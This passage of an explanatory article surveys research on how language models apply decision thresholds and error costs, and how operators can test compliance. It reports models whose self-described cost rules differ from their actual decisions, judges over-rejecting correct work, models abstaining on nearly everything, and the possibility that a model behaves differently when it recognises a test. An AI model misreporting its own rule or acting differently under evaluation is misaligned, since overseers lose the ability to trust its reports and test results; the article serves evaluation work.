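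Sensitivity to wording was harder to fix. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions that the first OLMo model answered at a threshold of 75 percent rose from 1 percent to at least 93 percent. The four-threshold version also answered 93 percent, so training on more thresholds did not preserve abstention. The same request reduces abstention in untrained models too. When the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for a wrong answer, the first model answered 32 to 42 percent of questions, and this share did not fall as the penalty grew.

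A product team could easily add such a line for style and remove most of the trained caution without noticing. A threshold in ordinary code is less exposed, since the extra line can affect it only by changing the answer or its score. Liu and colleagues trained an adjustable model whose setting is supplied outside the prompt. It handled unseen settings more smoothly than Moon's, though on a quite different task.

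### Context that makes a model judge stricter or more lenient

A model's criterion can also move when nobody has mentioned caution. Two 2026 studies show this in models that check other models' work. In this task, a false alarm means rejecting correct work and a miss means accepting flawed work.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models judge restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke one, such as the budget, and the customer review that exposed the problem was always visible. The researchers varied only the account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation. A long account full of claimed checks made the judges stricter. Compared with no account, it raised false alarms from 39 to 60 percent, while the judges caught about 99 percent of the flawed recommendations in both cases. The criterion moved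 from −0.94 to −1.59, toward rejection, and sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 2.42 to 2.66.

Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96 percent of correct recommendations when given the most elaborate account, up from 58 percent with no account, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points. About 60 percent of the false alarms included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that objection and many of the false alarms, but longer accounts still led to more rejections in the three non-Claude models. The planted errors were easy to find, so the study doesn't show whether a persuasive account could hide a subtler error.

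Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Their LLM judges checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs, the conversation contained an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. This exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, in all 15 combinations of three open models and five wordings. The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15. No change in sensitivity was statistically reliable, though the test for sensitivity was only half as precise.

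In one of these models, Qwen3.6-35B, the earlier exchange reduced false alarms by 3.6 points, while a strongly worded instruction to be lenient reduced them by only 1.8, which could have been chance. An incidental feature of a conversation may therefore matter more than an explicit request. In one of two Gemma models, however, the earlier exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded both Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them.

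Whether such a shift does harm depends on the cost ratio and on what share of the work is flawed. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the items are flawed, the stricter judging is worthwhile only when a miss costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. The table extends their calculation to a lower rate of flawed work and to the other study, using that study's rounded error rates with and without the earlier exchange.

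| Change in context | Worthwhile if half the items are flawed | Worthwhile if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed account (stricter) | Cost ratio above 15 | Above 135 |
| Earlier repair, Qwen3.6-27B (more lenient) | Cost ratio below 9 | Below 84 |
| Earlier repair, Qwen3.6-35B (more lenient) | Cost ratio below 2 | Below 20 |
| Earlier repair, Ministral-3-14B (more lenient) | Cost ratio below 5 | Below 49 |

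With the running example's ratio of 20, the stricter judging would help and the leniency would hurt if half the items were flawed. If only a tenth were flawed, the stricter judging would hurt, while the leniency would help two of the three models and barely affect the third. These limits are rough because they depend on very small differences in the number of misses.

The judges in both studies received no information about error costs. The results show that an unspecified criterion can shift with the surrounding text, but not whether stating a cost ratio would prevent this.

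### From gambles to classification

A verdict can be written as a gamble. In the running example, allowing an item with a 10 percent chance of being harmful means a 10 percent chance of losing 20, and flagging it means a 90 percent chance of losing 1. A model that handles gambles well may still not classify well, because classifying requires it to do more than the gamble tests do.

A classifier would have to estimate the probability of harm itself and count harm to other people as a loss. The evidence on the second requirement is discouraging. After distillation of its best description, Gemma-4-31B made the target choice in 81 percent of gambles over computing time, up from 23 percent, but in gambles over lives saved the figure stayed at 15 percent. The description covered only the agent's own resources, so the model arguably applied it as written. Tie training, which had no such description,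 raised the figure for lives only to 35 percent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* likewise found that trained attitudes to risk extended beyond the two-option gambles used in training, but that the shift was strongest in the areas closest to the training data.

The model would also need the right attitude to the costs, and that attitude isn't risk aversion, because the cost ratio already accounts for the asymmetry. Suppose that a model had learned a risk-averse utility of −e^(0.1c) for a cost of c. It would flag an item when

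(1 − p)(e^0.1 − 1) < p(e^2 − 1), that is, when p > 1.6%.

This model would behave as if a miss were 61 times as bad as a false alarm, although its operator had specified 20. Training a screening model to be generally risk-averse could thus count the same asymmetry twice. It would be more useful for the model to transfer the skill of weighing stated costs against probabilities, including to tasks where the costs make "allow" the safe default.

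Nobody appears to have tested this. Zhang et al. and Dhoot et al. measured budgets, expressed attitudes and choices between gambles, but neither gave their trained models a classification task with unequal error costs.

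## How can one test whether a model follows its declared rule?

An operator can build a test of whether a particular model follows a particular rule. The test requires a few hundred items, the prompt that the system will use, and a way to change the costs in that prompt. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the model can't pass for the wrong reason.

### Writing the rule as expected verdicts

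The first step is to replace "when in doubt, flag" with the action the rule requires for each probability and each pair of costs. The table does this for a screening classifier that can only flag or allow. Each column heading gives the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm and the resulting threshold.

| Probability of harm | 20 and 1 (4.8%) | 4 and 1 (20%) | 1 and 1 (50%) | 1 and 4 (80%) | 1 and 20 (95.2%) |
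|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 10% | Flag | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 30% | Flag | Flag | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 60% | Flag | Flag | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| 90% | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Allow |
| 98% | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A model that always flags gets half of these 30 verdicts right. A model that ignores the costs and always uses a cut-off of 50 percent gets 24 right, or 80 percent, which might look like reasonable compliance. It errs in exactly the six cells where the costs change the verdict, so the test should score those cells separately.

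In the two right-hand columns, "allow" is the safe default. These columns reveal a model that flags more readily whenever the prompt contains a large number, regardless of which error the number describes. One small model did this in the diabetes experiment. Such a model could still get all 18 verdicts right in the first three columns.

### Choosing the items

The probabilities in the table should be the model's own estimates, made with no error costs in the prompt, because the test checks how the model uses its estimates, not how good they are. Yamin and colleagues averaged five such estimates for each case in their test of small models.

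Most test items should lie close to the threshold, on both sides. For a threshold of 4.8 percent, these might be items to which the model assigns probabilities of 1 to 3 percent and 7 to 15 percent. The items below the threshold catch over-caution, since a model that flags everything slightly suspicious gets all the others right. The test also needs some obvious cases, such as a birthday greeting and an explicit threat. If a model flags the greeting, adjusting the threshold will not fix the problem.

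The operator should choose items using one set of estimates and score the model using a fresh set. Some items will have landed near the threshold by chance, and a second estimate will move them away from it.

Random variation also makes it harder to tell whether the costs have changed the model's estimates. Yamin and colleagues calculated how large the average change would look if the costs had no effect:

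√(2/π) × √(σ_d² + σ_e²/5)

Here σ_d is the spread of the estimates the model gives with its decisions, and σ_e is the spread of single estimates it gives when no error costs are stated. If both are 5 percentage points, random variation alone will make the average change look like 4.4 points. Only a larger change suggests that the stakes are affecting the model's estimates.

### Swapping labels and order

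A model may choose an option because of the option's position in the list. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the list of options for seven models that answer questions about images. This changed 3.5 to 36 percent of the answers on most datasets, and 30 to 45 percent on one set of difficult exam questions.

The direction of order bias can depend on how the question is asked. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that order had little effect on most models. However, GPT-5 mini favored the last-listed option by up to 23 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and the first-listed option by 16 points when it restated its answer freely.

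These effects matter most for the items a threshold test relies on. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and found that changing an option's position could change the value a model attached to it. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so the change affected their choices only when two options were nearly equal, as they are for an item close to the threshold.

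Telling a model that the order of the options is random doesn't remove the bias, according to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models. The operator has to run both orders, which doubles the number of calls. The operator also has to swap the option names because, according to *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), part of the bias attaches to identifiers such as "A" and "B". With two orders and two ways of assigning the letters, each item has four versions. The operator should report both the average and how often the verdict differs between versions, because the average alone can hide that a model is following the letter.

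### Control lines and unfamiliar wording

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's verdicts, so a test needs a control sentence unrelated to error costs. In Moon's experiments, a request to keep replies short served as the control, and it lowered abstention. If the control sentence changes the verdicts about as much as a change in the stated costs does, the effect of changing the costs is poor evidence that the model weighed them.

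Yamin and colleagues replaced each sentence about costs with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as a sentence about how long the intervention takes. This prevented the models from using the prompt's length to detect that the costs were missing.

If the operator has tuned the prompt or trained the model, the test should also include wordings and subjects absent from the tuning. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned their small models to apply stated costs, using descriptions that ranged from insurance to bets. After training with written reasoning, two of the Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 percent of cases with familiar types of description, but with unfamiliar types they did worse than before training. On new subjects, the models that answered directly applied the costs almost the same way as on familiar ones, but the costs shifted their probability estimates two to three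 times as much.

### Looking for contradictions across thresholds

One useful check requires no probability estimates. As the penalty for misses rises, a classifier may switch from allowing an item to flagging it, but it should never switch back. Similarly, a model that abstains on a question at one confidence threshold should abstain at every higher one.

Moon ran this check on 12 checkpoints of small open models, with thresholds of 50, 75, 90, 95 and 99 percent. The share of questions on which a checkpoint contradicted itself, for instance by abstaining at 75 percent and answering at 90, ranged from 1.4 to 40.1 percent and averaged 13.5 percent. The highest figure came from the final version of OLMo 3 7B, which abstained on about 70 percent of questions at the 75 percent threshold. If it had abstained at random at that rate at every threshold, it would have contradicted itself on 71 percent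 of questions, so its decisions were somewhat consistent, but not very.

Moon warns against reading these shares as failure rates. A stricter threshold might change the model's confidence in its answer, so a reversal could be consistent with the rule. Trivial differences between prompts can also change a close decision. An operator can estimate the effect of these differences by rewording the prompt at a fixed threshold and counting how many verdicts change.

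Passing the check is weak evidence that a model follows its declared rule, because a model that gives every item the same verdict never contradicts itself. When the prompt included the "I abstain" line, contradictions fell to between 0.2 and 7.6 percent, largely because the models abstained on nearly everything.

### Supplying the probability

If a model breaks the rule, it may have misjudged the probability or misapplied the threshold. To separate the two, Moon showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ran from 20 to 95 percent.

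Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should flip the decision when the stated probability is 70 percent, but not when it is 40 or 95 percent. Moon's score is the average change in cases where the decision should flip, minus the average change in cases where it should stay the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small checkpoints averaged 0.04.

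A model can also score low because it applies the right cut-offs loosely. If its response were gradual enough, such a model would score only 0.22. Moon therefore estimated the cut-offs as well. As the stated threshold rose from 50 to 75 to 90 percent, the point at which the final version of OLMo 3 switched rose only from 55 to 64 to 68 percent.

Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when these models had to decide about their own answers without being given a probability, the same rise in the threshold increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

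It seems likely that the two models could compare a given number with a threshold but did not do the same with their own uncertainty. A model could also respond this weakly while following the rule if its confidence were very high or very low for nearly every answer, but the models' reported confidence doesn't fit that explanation. Qwen3-14B reported at least 90 percent confidence in 87 percent of its answers, but abstained on 63 percent of questions when the threshold was 50 percent.

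The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51 on this check when the prompt described only an unnamed answer and its probability, but 0.03 to 0.05 when it included a real question. Some models also weighted the supplied probability about equally with their own assessment of the answer. An operator should therefore run the check on real items, and shouldn't take success as proof that the model will follow the rule when nobody supplies the probability.

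### Recovering the implied cost ratio

A compliance rate shows how often a model breaks the declared rule, while the cost ratio implied by its decisions shows which rule it seems to follow instead. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) calls the problem of inferring costs from decisions inverse decision theory. It scales the two error costs to add up to 1, so the only unknown is the cost of a false positive, which then equals the break-even threshold.

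Suppose a model's operator has declared a cost ratio of 20, and the model flags these shares of items:

| Model's estimate of harm | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 2% | 10% | 36% | 62% | 90% |

The declared rule would flag all of them. The model flags and allows equally often at 25 percent, so the implied cost ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

With more data, the operator can fit the log-odds curve that Smolin and Wilder used to compare thresholds under three wordings. If a is the curve's intercept and b is its slope, the implied ratio is e^(a/b). In the example, a is 2.2 and b is 2, so the ratio is again 3. A slope near zero means that no single ratio describes the model's behaviour.

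The implied ratio can also be used to measure how serious each violation is. Allowing an item at 6 percent instead of flagging it adds only 0.26 to the expected cost, while allowing one at 25 percent adds 4.25. Two models with the same compliance rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

High ratios are difficult to measure because a small change in the threshold changes the ratio a lot. A model that starts flagging at 4 percent has an implied ratio of 24, while one that starts at 6 percent has a ratio of about 16. If a model states its probabilities only in multiples of five, and flags at 5 percent but not at 0, the operator learns only that the ratio is at least 19. The operator learns even less if the model flags everything.

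The operator should also estimate the ratio with no costs in the prompt. In the triage experiment, Yamin and colleagues found that models' default ratios differed widely and changed with the level of reasoning, so a model may match the declared ratio by chance. They recommend testing at several ratios, because a test at only one can make a poorly controlled model look good or a controllable one look dangerous.

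### Comparing reported costs with implied costs

Asking a model what ratio it uses would be much easier. Yamin and colleagues tested this approach in their revealed-preference study of May 2026. They gave GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers found the relative costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, given its probability estimates. Separately, they asked each model what costs it would use.

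The models' reports generally overstated how much worse they treated a miss than a false alarm. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched those implied by each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt and inferred the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred, with the estimate in the prompt |
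|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. The measure also overrates a model that defers on almost every case, as several did in some tasks, because a very low deferral cost explains all of its decisions. Even so, the gap for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 is too large for anyone to accept a model's description of its own rule as evidence that it follows that rule.

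The last column is more surprising because the prompt gave each model only its own earlier probability estimate. Adding this number made the models defer less and changed the costs implied by their decisions, which agrees with Moon's results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Supplying a probability removes the model's doubt about the facts, but it can also change how the model decides.

Despite these problems, the implied costs were a useful description of behaviour. When the researchers stated new costs in the prompt, they could predict the resulting improvement fairly well by assuming that the models adopted those costs exactly (a correlation of 0.56), and much better by using the costs that the models' new decisions implied (0.91). Most of the shortfall therefore came from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly, rather than from decisions that followed no costs at all. The ratio moved the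 wrong way in some settings, including 12.5 percent of those for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

### Allowing "equal" or "depends"

A test's result can depend on which replies it allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 language models. The models first compared the values in general terms, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The study measured agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

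When the models had to pick a side every time, the agreement between their general comparisons and their choices in dilemmas varied greatly. Letting them answer "equal" or "depends" to the general comparisons raised the agreement for most models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many of them.

Both changes come partly from the scoring, which drops every neutral answer. In the general comparisons, this removed weak preferences and left the strong ones. In the dilemmas, some models gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models act against their values. More capable models showed closer agreement in only one of the three versions, the one that allowed neutral answers in the general comparisons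 alone.

Measured compliance with a tie-breaking rule depends on how the test scores unclear answers. Suppose a model should flag 100 items near the threshold, and it flags 45, allows 5 and calls 50 "unclear". Compliance is 90 percent if the operator excludes the unclear items from the score, but 45 percent if they count as allowed because the live system lets them through. The test should give the model the same reply options as the live system and score each reply by the action the system would take in response.

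### How many items the test needs

For an expected compliance rate q and a margin of error m, the usual formula for the number of items is

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m².

Estimating a rate of 90 percent with a margin of error of 5 points takes about 138 near-threshold items. An operator who wants that precision at several cost ratios needs about 138 items near the threshold for each ratio.

An observed rate of 90 percent on 138 items doesn't show that the true rate is at least 90 percent. To be 95 percent sure that it is, the operator needs the model to get at least 131 of the items right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested cut-offs chosen without such a margin, so that the observed error rate just met a target. The true error rate exceeded the target in 39 to 53 percent of random samples.

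Some errors should almost never happen, such as allowing an explicit threat. If a model makes none in 300 items, the operator can be 95 percent sure that the true rate is below about 1 percent. A single error raises that bound to about 1.6 percent.

These figures assume 300 different items. Thirty items in ten wordings each also produce 300 verdicts, but if the model treats all wordings of an item alike, the operator has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is 9.5 percent. It is better to add new items before adding wordings.

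Setting a threshold from real outcomes can take far more data when the cost ratio is extreme, because the result may depend on a few errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that, at a ratio of 100, one fine-tuned model had an error cost of 0.90 per item with a threshold fitted to labelled cases and 0.59 with the threshold from the standard formula. Fitting a threshold to local cases is therefore risky if few of them are costly mistakes.

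### What the test can't observe

All these methods rely on the probabilities a model reports, since nobody can observe its underlying estimates directly. The model that switched at 25 percent might be applying the right rule but reporting probabilities that are too high. If about 5 percent of the items it rates at 25 percent turn out to be harmful, its verdicts are close to what a ratio of 20 requires. The operator should therefore check the reported probabilities against outcomes before concluding that the model misapplies the costs.

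Random errors in the reports matter less. In the revealed-preference study, adding noise that changed the estimates by about 10 percent on average moved the implied ratios by at most 2.5 percent. A consistent bias does not average out. Reported confidence may also partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer, as Kumaran found.

Graders can disagree about what a model decided. Moon scored the same OLMo 3 replies in two ways at a threshold of 75 percent. The score was −0.23 when an LLM judged whether each reply amounted to an abstention, and −0.54 when a simple rule checked the first sentence for a declared abstention. Nearly all of the difference came from how the methods counted abstentions. For one reasoning model, the LLM counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1 percent. On a random sample checked by hand, the LLM was right 97 percent of the time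 and the rule 84 percent. But if the live system uses a simple rule to read the model's verdicts, the test should use that rule too, because its mistakes will affect users.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neat invented cases and prompts that cycle through a series of cost ratios look little like ordinary traffic. The operator can reduce this risk by mixing test items into copies of real traffic, in the usual format, and comparing the cost ratio implied by the model's decisions there with the ratio from the original test. A large gap may mean the model treats tests differently, although differences between the items could also cause it. Applying the threshold in ordinary code removes part of the problem, because the code follows the same rule in a test and in use, but the model still supplies the probability and could estimate it differently when it recognises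 a test.
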